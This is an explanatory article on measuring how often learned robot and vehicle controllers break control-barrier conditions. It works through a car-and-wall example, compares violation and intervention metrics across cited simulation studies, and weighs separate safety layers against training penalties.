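# Learned controllers that propose unsafe actions: measuring barrier violations and the case for a separate safety layer

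## What it means for a controller to break a barrier condition

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn what a machine observes into the action the machine should take next. Researchers have trained such controllers to drive cars, fly quadrotors and walk on two or four legs. A controller that performs well overall can still sometimes propose an action that puts the machine on course for a crash. Control engineers test for such actions with the barrier condition, a mathematical limit on how fast an action may reduce the machine's remaining safety margin. Researchers can use this test to count unsafe proposals, but they disagree about how to deal with them. Some want to train the controller until it stops making them, some want to test the finished controller or prove it safe before deployment, and some want a separate component that checks every action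 before it reaches the machine.

The vocabulary comes from control theory. The state is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one instant, such as the position and speed of a car on a straight road. The action is what the controller commands, such as a braking force. The policy, another name for the learned controller, is the function that maps observations to actions. The dynamics are the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. The policy and the dynamics form a closed loop, often repeated many times a second, in which each action changes the state that the policy responds to next. A poor action therefore also worsens the state from which the next decision starts.

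Most policies come from reinforcement learning or imitation learning. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the policy acts, the resulting state earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network towards actions that increase total reward. An industrial arm that learns to place objects by this trial and error may damage itself or injure a worker, so most such training happens in simulation. In imitation learning, the network copies an existing controller or a human. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) minimises the average difference between the network's action and a reference controller's action, subject to added safety constraints. These constraints are necessary because neither total reward nor average similarity includes a safety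 limit unless a designer adds one.

### Broken limits, lost states and unsafe actions

People use "unsafe" to describe a state that already violates a limit, a state from which a violation is unavoidable, and an action that reduces the safety margin too quickly. In practice, these often occur a second or more apart.

The failure set consists of all states that break a limit. In the motor-racing example of *Safety with Agency* (2025), it contains every state in which the car is off the track or touching another car. These states are easy to define and detect, but a controller that only tries to avoid them can still crash. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that some states outside the failure set leave no way to avoid entering it later.

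*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which every path the aircraft could physically fly eventually passes through forbidden space. An aircraft that cannot hover can be in such a state even with plenty of open air ahead. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) works through the simplest case, a robot driving at a wall. On a chart of position against speed, a parabola traced by maximum braking separates the states from which the robot can still stop in time from those from which it cannot. The inevitable collision states lie between that parabola and the wall.

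The safe set contains the states from which permitted actions can always keep the system within its limits. It excludes the failure set and any state that leads there unavoidably. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the constraint set, the states that would be acceptable if the controller had no limitations, from the smaller safe set that remains once the control system's real limitations are considered. The safe set therefore depends on the machine's abilities as well as its limits, so better brakes would enlarge it without changing the constraint set. The largest possible safe set is called the viability kernel. Designers often use a smaller one that they can compute, so a system outside the designer's safe set may still be able to stay within its limits.

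A policy can take an unsafe action even in a safe state. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car does not leave the road at that moment, but it may enter a state from which leaving the road is unavoidable. A monitor that checks only for broken limits detects nothing until later, when no action can help. Catching the steering error as it happens requires measuring how much safety margin is left and how fast the action is reducing it.

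### The barrier function and the barrier condition

The barrier function, written h, supplies the measure. It is a number computed from the state, positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. An action cannot change h in an instant, but it does determine how fast h rises or falls, and the barrier condition puts a limit on the fall:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h under the action in question, and α is a positive number that the designer picks. The condition dh/dt ≥ −αh lets h fall no faster than α times its current value. This limit is loose deep inside the safe set and tightens as h shrinks. At the edge, where h is zero, h may not fall at all. Wabersich and colleagues compare the effect to braking, since the system may approach the edge if it slows down on the way. Because dh/dt depends on the action, the condition turns a limit on states into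 a limit on actions, which a computer can check before the machine moves.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the condition to a theorem that Nagumo published in the 1940s. The theorem shows that, for a smooth h whose slope does not vanish on the edge of a set, a system stays inside the set exactly when dh/dt is at least zero everywhere on that edge. It places no condition on the interior. Early versions for systems with a controller were stricter than safety needs, because they required an action that keeps h from falling at every point in the set. The version with α = 1 had already appeared in viability theory, the branch of mathematics that gave the viability kernel its name. The current general form, in which any strictly increasing function that passes through zero can replace multiplication by α, came out of work on cruise control and lane keeping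 in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016).

Computers act in steps, so a discrete version is needed too. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the idea over for two-legged robots. In the notation of Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, it is

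h(next) ≥ (1 − η) · h(now)

with η above 0 and at most 1. An η of 0.1 means that one step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining h. As *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, smaller values force a slower decay and keep the machine further from the edge. At η = 1 the condition asks only that the next h not be negative.

A system that starts in the safe set and meets this condition at every step never leaves it. If h is zero or positive at the start, the right-hand side of the condition is also zero or positive, because the factor (1 − η) is never negative. So h is still zero or positive after one step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) give this proof in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* and show that after t steps,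 h is at least (1 − η)^t times its starting value. With a starting h of 2 and η = 0.1, h is at least 0.70 after ten steps and at least about 0.01 after fifty. It can keep shrinking towards zero but never becomes negative. In continuous time, the corresponding lower bound is the starting h times e^(−αt).

Ahmadi and colleagues warn that Nagumo's test, which checks only the boundary of the set, does not carry over to discrete time. A discrete-time system can jump from inside the set to outside it without ever being on the boundary, so the check has to cover the whole set.

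For the argument to hold, every state in the safe set must have at least one permitted action that meets the condition, which is what makes h a control barrier function. The controller must also take such an action at every step. If it fails once, the guarantee lapses, but the machine will not necessarily crash. If h is still zero or positive after the bad step, the induction can start again from there.

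### A car and a wall

Take a car 12 m from a wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². At full braking it needs v²/(2·5) = 10 m to stop. Let h be the distance to the wall minus that stopping distance:

h = distance − v²/(2·5) = 12 − 10 = 2

So h is the distance in metres that would remain after an emergency stop begun now. Ames, Xu and colleagues built their lane-keeping function the same way, as the room left before the lane limit minus the distance needed to cancel the car's sideways speed. Ames, Coogan and colleagues give a general method, in which h is the smallest clearance that would ever occur during a chosen evasive manoeuvre begun from the present state.

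If the car brakes at b m/s², the distance to the wall shrinks at 10 m/s and the stopping distance shrinks at v·b/5 = 2b m/s, because the car is slowing. Hence dh/dt = −10 + 2b. With α = 1, the condition is −10 + 2b + 2 ≥ 0, which requires braking of at least 4 m/s². Full braking gives dh/dt = 0, which satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0, so a permitted action exists in all those states.

| Braking proposed (m/s²) | dh/dt | dh/dt + h | Condition | h after 0.1 s | Outcome if the car holds it |
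|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | met | 2.00 | stops 2 m short of the wall |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | just met | 1.80 | hits the wall at 2 m/s |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | broken | 1.61 | hits the wall at 5.3 m/s |
| 0 | −10 | −8 | broken | 1.00 | hits the wall at 10 m/s |

A policy that proposes braking at 3 m/s² breaks the condition, but a tenth of a second later h is about 1.6, so the car can still stop with more than a metre and a half to spare. The proposal also breaks the discrete version, because with η = 0.1 the next h has to be at least 1.8 and it is 1.61. If the policy brakes at 4.2 m/s² at the next step, it meets the condition again, and the lapse has reduced the clearance by about 20 cm.

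If the controller keeps braking at a constant 3 m/s², h falls by 0.4 m for every metre the car travels. The action is unsafe from the start, but h reaches zero only after 5 m, a little over half a second later, when the car is 7 m from the wall and still moving at 8.4 m/s. From then on the car is in an inevitable collision state. It hits the wall about a second later, which breaks the limit.

Braking at 4 m/s², as in the table row, meets the condition, but a car that held that braking constant would still hit the wall, if gently. Passing the test means only that h is not falling too fast now, so the car is protected by repeating the test at each step. At the next step, the condition requires slightly harder braking, about 4.06 m/s².

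The third column is the most relevant for judging a policy. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, compute its counterpart for simulated cars at an intersection by evaluating the barrier condition at the learned policy's actions. A negative value is a violation, and its magnitude shows how severe the violation is. This distinguishes a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² from a proposal not to brake at all, while a yes-or-no test would count both as violations.

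A safety layer is a component outside the policy that runs this kind of check on each proposed action. It replaces any unsafe action with either a simple fallback controller's command or the nearest action that passes. The action that reaches the machine is the executed action, which for this car would be 4 m/s² instead of the 3 m/s² the policy proposed.

### Every violation is relative to a chosen h and a model

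The verdicts in the table depend on the choice of α as well as on the car's state. With α = 2, the required braking drops to 3 m/s², so the proposal that broke the condition now just meets it, although the state and h are unchanged. Setting α = 0 gives the older rule that h may never fall, under which a car moving towards the wall would have to brake at full force at any distance, even half a kilometre away.

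Whether a state counts as safe also depends on the choice of h. For cruise control, Ames, Xu and colleagues start with the rule that the following distance in metres should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. If a car is 12 metres from a wall and travelling at 10 metres per second, treating the wall as a stationary car gives h = 12 − 18 = −6, so the car is outside the safe set before the policy proposes an action. To account for limited braking, they derive two more functions for the same car, a simple one that they call conservative and a more complicated one that they call optimal. Wabersich and colleagues show a similar difference for an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end by a motor, with fixed limits on angle, speed and torque. The safe set of their barrier function is notably smaller than the one they get by computing numerically which states can still avoid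 failure. The states in the larger set but not the smaller one are safe under one h and unsafe under the other.

A careless choice of h can also leave the test unable to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. If h were the distance to the wall, dh/dt would be −10 whatever the driver did, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. With α = 1 the condition would read −10 + 12 ≥ 0, and every action would pass, even full acceleration. Designers therefore include speed in h, or extend the condition to higher derivatives of h until the action appears. Kushwaha and Biron, for instance, combine a drone's altitude with its vertical speed when thrust cannot affect altitude within one step.

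Finally, checking the barrier condition means predicting how an action will change h, which requires a model of the dynamics. The car's h assumes brakes that deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road where they deliver only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 12.5 m and h is −0.5 m, so the car cannot stop in time, even though the calculation with the dry-road figure still gives an h of 2 m. When the model is learned from data, the guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. Kushwaha and Biron tighten the barrier condition by a margin that allows for model error. They prove that one step of their safety layer preserves the barrier condition if an action that meets the tightened condition is available and the model's error stays within that margin.

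## How to count violations, and what each count means

An action in a given state either satisfies the barrier condition or violates it. To describe a whole policy, an evaluator checks the condition over many states and summarizes the results as a rate. Several quantities are called the "violation rate", and they can differ widely for the same policy. In Kushwaha and Biron's simulations, two-legged robots with a safety layer exceeded their speed limit on 2.4% of time steps, but in about 80% of runs.

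### Five quantities from one log

An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to a time limit or a crash. At every step the log needs the state x, the proposed action p and the executed action e. The shortfall of an action a is the amount by which it misses the discrete barrier condition:

shortfall(x, a) = max(0, (1 − η) · h(x) − h(next state after a))

For the car 12 m from the wall, with η = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.19 m if the car brakes at 3 m/s² and 0.80 m if it does not brake.

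| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Proposal violation rate | steps with shortfall(x, p) > 0, divided by all steps |
| Executed violation rate | steps with shortfall(x, e) > 0, divided by all steps |
| Unsafe episode rate | episodes that break a safety limit at least once, divided by all episodes |
| Intervention rate | steps on which e differs from p, divided by all steps |
| Mean size of violation | sum of shortfall(x, p), divided by the number of steps with shortfall(x, p) > 0 |

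The proposal violation rate describes the policy alone, while the executed violation rate describes the policy and the safety layer together. A good layer keeps the executed rate near zero no matter how often the policy proposes unsafe actions. Without a layer, e always equals p, so the two rates are equal and the intervention rate is zero.

The unsafe episode rate counts episodes in which the system breaks a limit, rather than violations of the barrier condition. A car that brakes too weakly for one step and then recovers raises the proposal violation rate but not the unsafe episode rate.

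For an executed action, the log contains the next state, so the evaluator can compute the next h from a measurement. If the safety layer replaced the proposal, the machine never reached the state that the proposal would have produced. The evaluator has to predict that state with a model or, in a simulation, copy the current state and try the proposed action there. An error in the model becomes an error in the proposal violation rate.

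Counting violations requires a convention for states already outside the safe set. Taken literally, the condition requires an h of −2 to rise to at least −1.8 in one step. Kushwaha and Biron require only that a negative h not decrease. A policy that stays a fixed distance beyond the limit violates the literal condition at every step but never violates theirs.

The mean shortfall can also hide the cases that matter most, so some evaluators use the maximum, the sum or the duration. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) uses all three for a disc-shaped agent in a simulated task called TwoRoom. It measures how deep the raw commanded move would push the disc into an obstacle, before the simulator corrects the collision. An episode counts as violating if the depth exceeds 0.501 pixels in one step, the depths sum to more than 1.001 pixels, or the overlap lasts three steps in a row, so a long series of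 slight overlaps can count the same as one deep overlap.

Shortfalls have the same units as h, which are metres for the car but might be radians for a tilting pole. To compare violations of different barriers, an evaluator can use the smallest change that would have made the action pass. For the car braking at 3 m/s², that change is 1 m/s².

### Taking the measurement

The procedure has five steps:

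1. Freeze the policy. Stop training and switch off the random exploration that training adds. Any later update produces a new policy with its own rates.
2. Fix the starting states. Draw them from a stated distribution inside the safe set before looking at any results, and give every controller in the comparison the same ones.
3. At each time step, evaluate the barrier condition on the proposed action, before a layer can change it. If there are several barriers, count the step when the action breaks any of them.
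4. Log the shortfall for each barrier, with the executed action and the state that followed. Ignore shortfalls smaller than a stated numerical tolerance.
5. Aggregate by step and by episode, separately for each trained policy before averaging over policies.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the first two steps. The experiments tested 12 frozen controllers, 11 learned and one a conventional driver model, for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the car ahead. Each controller faced four physical conditions, such as a heavier car or a slope, and two manoeuvres by the lead car. With 25 starting states per combination, this made 2,400 episodes of up to 500 steps of a tenth of a second each. Every safety layer got the same starting states and lead-car movements,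 so differences in outcome came from the layers rather than luck.

Badly chosen starting states can invalidate a violation count. An earlier version of Kushwaha and Biron's paper reported that their method cut violations on a quadrotor tracking task by 96.8%. When they audited the study, they found that the benchmark software had replaced their starting ranges with its own defaults without warning. About a third of the two-dimensional quadrotor episodes and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones began outside the tilt-angle limit. The three-dimensional quadrotor's figure-eight path also exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps, so even a policy that tracked it perfectly would have violated that limit. Kushwaha and Biron have since withdrawn the 96.8% figure. In the corrected study, they draw starting states from the central half of each permitted interval and scale the path by 0.7.

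When some episodes end early, the violation rate depends on how the episodes are combined. Suppose one episode crashes after 20 steps, 10 of them violations, and another runs for 500 steps without any. Pooling all the steps gives 10 out of 520, or 1.9%, while averaging the two episodes' rates gives 25%. Pooling can make a policy that crashes quickly look better than one that keeps running with violations, because the crashed episodes contribute few steps. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) avoid a related problem in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, where they measure how often their safety layer accepts proposals. They count every step after an early end as a rejection, so a crash can never improve the score.

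### The rate depends on the states visited

A step rate is an average over states, so a policy's rate depends on which states are counted. The evaluator can run the policy alone and record the check's result without acting on it, run the policy behind a working safety layer, or sample states directly instead of collecting them from runs. These methods can give very different rates for the same policy.

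When Xu and Alrifaee tested their intersection policies, they solved the safety layer's optimisation problem at each step to find how large a correction it would have made, but executed the policy's own action. They call this measure the "CBF activation degree", after control barrier functions. It was 1.3% for their best policy trained with a reward based on the barrier condition. For the best policies trained with conventional rewards, it was 1.9% when the reward was based on time to collision and 10.0% when it was based on distance.

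When the policy runs alone, the count includes violations in states that its own mistakes led to, where further mistakes are likely. How much this affects the count depends on the simulator. Xu and Alrifaee's simulator returns a vehicle to an entry of the intersection after a collision, which cuts short any run of bad states.

A policy visits different states when a working safety layer corrects its actions than when it runs alone. The layer may hold the machine at the edge of the safe set while the policy keeps pushing outwards, so one bad tendency adds hundreds of violations to the count. It may also keep the machine away from the states that the policy handles worst. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the layer changed only 1.8% of the actions proposed by policies that had trained with it. When the same policies ran without the layer, 29.5% of episodes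 broke a limit that it had been protecting.

Sampling gives every state in the chosen region equal weight, whether or not the machine would ever reach it. An earlier paper, *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023), shows how far the result can be from what happens in a run. It trained networks to imitate model predictive control, a method that optimises a sequence of actions at every step. One network controlled a simulated stirred-tank chemical reactor, and the other a simulated quadcopter near a wall. Each network produced a plan of ten actions, which a separate check accepted only if it kept to all the limits and scored at least as well on the control objective as a stored safe plan.

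On 100,000 random states that were not in the training data, the reactor network's plan stayed within the limits in 99% of cases and the quadcopter network's in 72%. Hose and colleagues then ran the networks alone from random starting states that allowed a safe plan. The reactor stayed within its limits in 99.9% of runs and the quadcopter in 84.8%. In runs with the check, the check rejected the quadcopter's plan on 8.16% of steps, compared with the 28% of plans that were faulty in the sampled states. The rate was probably lower because a run soon brings the quadcopter close to its target, where planning is easier than at a random position and speed.

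Sampling is still useful for finding dangerous states that a few hundred runs would miss. But to estimate how often a machine will violate its limits in use, the evaluator has to run the policy as it will be deployed, with the safety layer only if the machine will use one.

### From steps to episodes

Suppose a policy violates on a share p of steps, each violation makes the episode unsafe, and every step is independent of the others. The chance that an episode of T steps contains at least one violation is then

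1 − (1 − p)^T

A violation rate that looks negligible per step can still make many episodes unsafe. If each step independently has a probability p = 0.1% of a violation, then 1 − 0.999^250, or 22%, of episodes with T = 250 steps would contain at least one.

Real violations are rarely independent. A car that follows too closely at one step will still be too close a tenth of a second later. If all episodes have the same length, an exact relation holds for any pattern of violations:

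share of episodes with a violation = p · T / k

where k is the average number of violating steps in those episodes that have any. With p = 0.1% and T = 250, the share is 25% if every violation falls in a different episode, 2.5% if violations come in groups of ten, and 0.1% if a few episodes consist of nothing else. The step rate alone cannot tell these cases apart.

Zhou and colleagues report both numbers. With one of their safety layers, 0.323% of steps were in violation. If violations were independent across the 500 steps of an episode, 80% of episodes would have been unsafe, but only 407 of the 2,400 were, or 17%. No episode ended early in a collision, so there were 1.2 million steps in total, and about 3,900 were in violation. If all of those fell within the 407 unsafe episodes, each unsafe episode had nine or ten on average, which is about one second of following too closely.

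Episode length changes both rates, and not always in the same direction. In a smaller set of 120 episodes, Zhou and colleagues counted 219 violating steps whether the episodes lasted 250 steps or 500, because the lead car last changes speed within the first 25 seconds. Doubling the length halved the step rate, from 0.73% to 0.37%, and left the share of unsafe episodes at 21%. When they stopped at 100 steps, around the time the lead car starts to brake, they counted only 18 violating steps, and 4% of episodes were unsafe. Without any safety layer, the share of unsafe episodes in a set of 120 rose from 33% at 100 steps to 92.5% at 500. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how long the episodes last and what happens in them.

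Counting unsafe episodes also gives a brief lapse the same weight as a collision. In the main comparison, an episode was unsafe if the gap to the lead car ever fell below 3 m plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. Without a safety layer, 1,399 of the 2,400 episodes were unsafe, and 904 of them ended in a collision. With a standard layer based on the barrier condition, 615 were still unsafe, but none had a collision. The count of unsafe episodes fell by a little over half, which on its own would not show that the layer eliminated collisions.

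### Policies without a safety layer on eight simulated tasks

Kushwaha and Biron's corrected study gives step and episode rates for several learners. Four of its tasks involve quadrotors flying in a vertical plane (2D) or in 3D, and two involve a pole on a cart (CartPole). Both groups include stabilization tasks (holding a position) and tracking tasks (following a moving reference). In two more tasks, a two-legged robot (Walker) and a running robot (HalfCheetah) must move forward without exceeding a speed limit.

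The learners without a safety layer are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization), and two variants of SAC that penalize violations. SAC-Penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation. SAC-Lagrangian adjusts that amount during training to hold violations to 1% of steps. KCBF-SAC is SAC trained and run with the paper's safety layer.

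Each learner was trained five times from different random seeds, and each resulting policy was run for 50 episodes without exploration noise, so every entry in the table summarises 250 episodes. The first number in a cell is the percentage of steps that break any limit. The second is the percentage of episodes that break a protected limit, one for which the safety layer has a barrier.

| Task | SAC | PPO | SAC-Penalty | SAC-Lagrangian | KCBF-SAC |
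|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole stabilization | 1.5 / 32.4 | 1.3 / 27.6 | 0.5 / 6.0 | 0.1 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| CartPole tracking | 5.3 / 58.0 | 8.3 / 74.4 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Quadrotor 2D stabilization | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Quadrotor 2D tracking | 6.3 / 39.2 | 7.2 / 40.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Quadrotor 3D stabilization | 7.0 / 2.8 | 12.4 / 10.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 6.3 / 0.0 |
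| Quadrotor 3D tracking | 12.2 / 2.0 | 21.4 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 12.6 / 0.0 |
| Walker | 87.9 / – | 19.3 / – | 0.0 / – | 1.3 / – | 2.4 / – |
| HalfCheetah | 98.1 / – | 0.0 / – | 0.0 / – | 0.0 / – | 0.0 / – |

The two numbers in a cell cover different sets of limits, so readers should not convert one into the other. For example, SAC on 3D quadrotor tracking has violations in 12.2% of steps, but only 2.0% of its episodes count as unsafe. If both numbers covered the same limits, the share of unsafe episodes could not be lower than the share of violating steps in episodes of equal length. On this task the safety layer protects only the minimum altitude, and the violating steps come mostly from limits on speed, angle and rotation that have no barrier. The layer did not reduce SAC's share of violating steps (12.2% without it, 12.6% with it), but it removed every violation of the protected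 limit. A fair summary should report both results.

Both numbers count states beyond a limit, after the action has taken effect. They are not proposal violation rates, because they leave out every unsafe proposal from which the policy recovered in time. For KCBF-SAC, Kushwaha and Biron also report how often the executed action broke the barrier condition itself. This happened on at most 0.1% of steps on the CartPole and quadrotor tasks, 1.9% on Walker and 4.8% on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the share of steps above the speed limit rounds to 0.0%, but 28% of separate test episodes went over the limit at least once.

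A capable policy can have a high violation rate. SAC on HalfCheetah exceeded the speed limit on 98.1% of steps because its reward favoured speed and nothing in its training discouraged speeding. It earned a total reward of 10,194, against 2,710 for KCBF-SAC. A low rate can also reflect a failure to learn the task. PPO never exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah, but it had not learned to run and its total reward was −65.

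In two further tasks, a simulated robot moves across a plane, and every limit that counts toward violations has a barrier. In the first task, the robot has to circle inside a square. SAC and PPO broke a limit in every episode, and KCBF-SAC in none. In the second, the robot has to run along a narrow corridor. SAC was unsafe in 66.8% of episodes, PPO in 72.0%, KCBF-SAC in 26.4% and SAC-Lagrangian in 16.4%, so the safety layer in KCBF-SAC did worse than the well-chosen penalty in SAC-Lagrangian.

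Each entry averages 250 episodes from only five policies, so one bad policy can dominate the result. One variant of KCBF-SAC had an average unsafe episode rate of 18% on CartPole tracking, all of it due to a single policy that had failed to learn and was unsafe in 92% of its episodes. Even if none of the 250 episodes has a violation, the true rate may not be zero, because the confidence bounds still include small positive rates.

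### Counting per opportunity

A policy that rarely gets into danger will have few violations even if it handles danger badly. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) account for this in *SafeManip*, which tested seven robot policies on simulated household tasks. They divided the number of violations, and separately the time spent in violation, by the number of events that create a safety obligation, such as the start of a grasp or the release of an object.

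Unsafe contact was the most frequent violation by raw count. Per event, on one of the two sets of tasks, it was about as likely as an unstable release, which has far fewer occasions to happen. On the same set, violations per event rose from about 0.03 on the shortest tasks to 0.075 on the longest, while the share of the run spent in violation per event fell. An episode rate would have merged these two trends into one number.

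Barrier violations can be corrected the same way, by counting them relative to the time spent near the edge of the safe set. Kushwaha and Biron call a step near active if the executed action satisfies the tightened condition by less than one further margin. For KCBF-SAC on 2D quadrotor tracking, 2.8% of steps were near active and 0.10% broke the barrier condition. On Walker, the figures were 69% and 1.9%. The walking robot's violation rate per step was almost twenty times higher, but it had 2.8 violations per 100 near-active steps, compared with 3.6 for the quadrotor. Most of the difference in the per-step rates came from how much time each robot spent near the edge.

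### Interventions without danger

The intervention rate is the easiest of the five quantities to collect, because it needs only a comparison of two actions, but it is also the easiest to misread. A higher rate does not necessarily mean that the controller is less safe on its own. In Hose and colleagues' experiments, the check replaced the reactor network's plan about six times as often as the quadcopter network's (48.8% of steps versus 8.16%). Yet without the check, the reactor network was safe in 99.9% of runs and the quadcopter network in only 84.8%.

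The reasons for the rejections explain the contradiction. The check also rejected safe plans that had a higher cost than the stored plan, because this rule makes the system settle at its target. Cost was a reason for 99.9% of the reactor's rejections, and a broken state limit was a reason for 0.2% (a plan can fail for more than one reason). For the quadcopter, a broken state limit was a reason for 72.5%. Multiplying the state-limit shares by the intervention rates shows that the proposed plan would have broken a state limit on about 0.1% of the reactor's steps and 5.9% of the quadcopter's. By that measure the quadcopter network was about sixty times worse, which fits the results of running the two networks alone.

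Clement and colleagues later showed how much the intervention rate depends on the layer's rules. They used the same kind of check but let a plan's cost slightly exceed that of the stored plan. The strict rule had been rejecting plans over negligible differences near the target, where both costs approach zero. With the new tolerance, the share of accepted proposals rose from 4.4% to 97.1% for a robot arm and from 35.7% to 98.3% for a vehicle avoiding obstacles. The arm's intervention rate fell from 95.6% to 2.9%, although the safety limits stayed the same. Across their four tasks, policies running without the check broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes.

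Intervention rates are also an unreliable way to compare safety layers. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, which used the same 12 controllers and starting states for each layer, the standard barrier-based layer changed 8.11% of actions, and 74.4% of episodes were safe. Their own layer, which adjusts its margin during the run, changed 6.63% of actions, and 94.3% of episodes were safe. This may be because a layer that corrects too weakly leaves the car close to the limit, where the layer soon has to correct again.

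Some layers intervene early on purpose. The layer in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) can change an action that already meets the barrier condition if a small correction now will avoid larger ones later. In a collision-avoidance test with 100 new starting states, this halved the total correction compared with a conventional layer. Other layers have barriers that flag harmless actions, which raises the intervention rate for no benefit. In either case, the evaluator has to check the raw proposals against the barrier condition separately to find the proposal violation rate.

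## The view that safety can be trained into the policy

Some researchers would rather train a policy that seldom needs correcting than rely on a safety layer to correct it. They accept that layers prevent violations, but object to the resources needed to run one and to the effects of correcting a policy that was trained without one.

Xu and Alrifaee argue for training safety into the policy because of the computing time a separate layer needs. A typical layer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. At an intersection, every pair of vehicles adds a barrier, and whether one car's action is safe depends on what the others do at the same moment. Eight vehicles make 28 pairs, and each vehicle also has two road edges to avoid, so the problem would have 44 linked conditions. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, raise a similar concern about humanoid robots, which have little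 computing power to spare and whose noisy sensors give a layer poor estimates of the state.

Computing time matters much less for a machine with few barriers. Kushwaha and Biron's layer took 52 to 180 microseconds per step on one processor core, with one to eight barriers. A robot that updates its commands 50 times a second has 20,000 microseconds for each step. Xu and Alrifaee don't report solve times, so we can't tell from their study how many vehicles would overload a layer.

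A safety layer can also cause a controller to fail at a task it would complete without the layer. Suppose a robot heads for a goal on the far side of a long wall. The layer removes the part of each command that points into the wall and keeps the rest, so the robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stays there, avoiding a crash but never reaching the goal. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) derives conditions under which a layer creates resting points that the original controller did not have, or lets the state drift without bound. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) identifies endless cycling as another possible failure.

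Chen and colleagues respond by tuning the controller and the layer together. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) also keeps the layer, and retrains the policy with information about the layer's constraints as an extra input. The stuck robot is therefore a good reason to train the policy to account for the barrier, but removing the layer would be justified only if the policy learned the constraint well enough to run without it.

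Training can also cover limits for which nobody has written a barrier. A safety layer needs a barrier function and a model for each limit, while a penalty needs only a simulator that detects when the policy breaks that limit. When Kushwaha and Biron combined their layer with a training penalty for all limits, the share of violating steps on the two 3D quadrotor tasks fell from 6.3% and 12.6% to 0.0%.

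### A fixed price for violations

The simplest method changes only the reward. On every step where the policy breaks a limit, the trainer subtracts a fixed amount w:

training reward = task reward − w · c

Here c is 1 on a violating step and 0 otherwise, so each violating step subtracts w from the total. The learning algorithm maximises this total as usual. If a shortcut gains 5 points of task reward and causes two violating steps, taking it raises the total whenever w is below 2.5.

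Kushwaha and Biron tested how much the penalty weight matters by retraining their penalised policies with a tenth of the original weight and with ten times the original weight. In each cell, the first number is the total task reward and the second is the percentage of unsafe episodes or, for Walker, the percentage of steps with a violation.

| Task | Weight × 0.1 | Original weight | Weight × 10 |
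|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole tracking | 139 / 56 | 136 / 1 | 135 / 0 |
| Quadrotor 3D tracking | 205 / 0 | 192 / 0 | 75 / 0 |
| Walker | 2,882 / 0.0 | 2,697 / 0.0 | 902 / 0.0 |

The cart-pole needs the highest penalty to be safe in every episode, but at that penalty the quadrotor loses 61% of its reward and the walking robot loses two thirds. The lowest penalty suits the quadrotor and the walking robot but leaves the cart-pole unsafe in more than half of its episodes. In the narrow-corridor task, Kushwaha and Biron chose a penalty weight at which one violating step cancelled about six to ten steps of ordinary reward. The resulting policies earned a reward of 116, compared with 846 without a penalty, and still broke a limit in 6% of episodes.

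### A price that follows a budget

A trainer can avoid guessing the price by stating how many violations are acceptable and letting the price adjust. The problem becomes to maximise the expected task reward R subject to C ≤ d, where C is the policy's average cost and d is the budget. In Kushwaha and Biron's version, C is the share of steps that break a limit and d is 1%. The trainer combines the two into one objective,

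R − λ(C − d)

in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of a violation. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure C.
2. Update the policy to increase task reward minus λ times cost.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d)), where β is a step size.

With β = 10, a policy that violates the constraint on 5% of steps raises λ by 0.4, and one that violates it on 0.5% lowers λ by 0.05. λ stops changing when the policy violates the constraint on exactly 1% of steps, or when λ reaches zero because the policy stays within that limit without any penalty.

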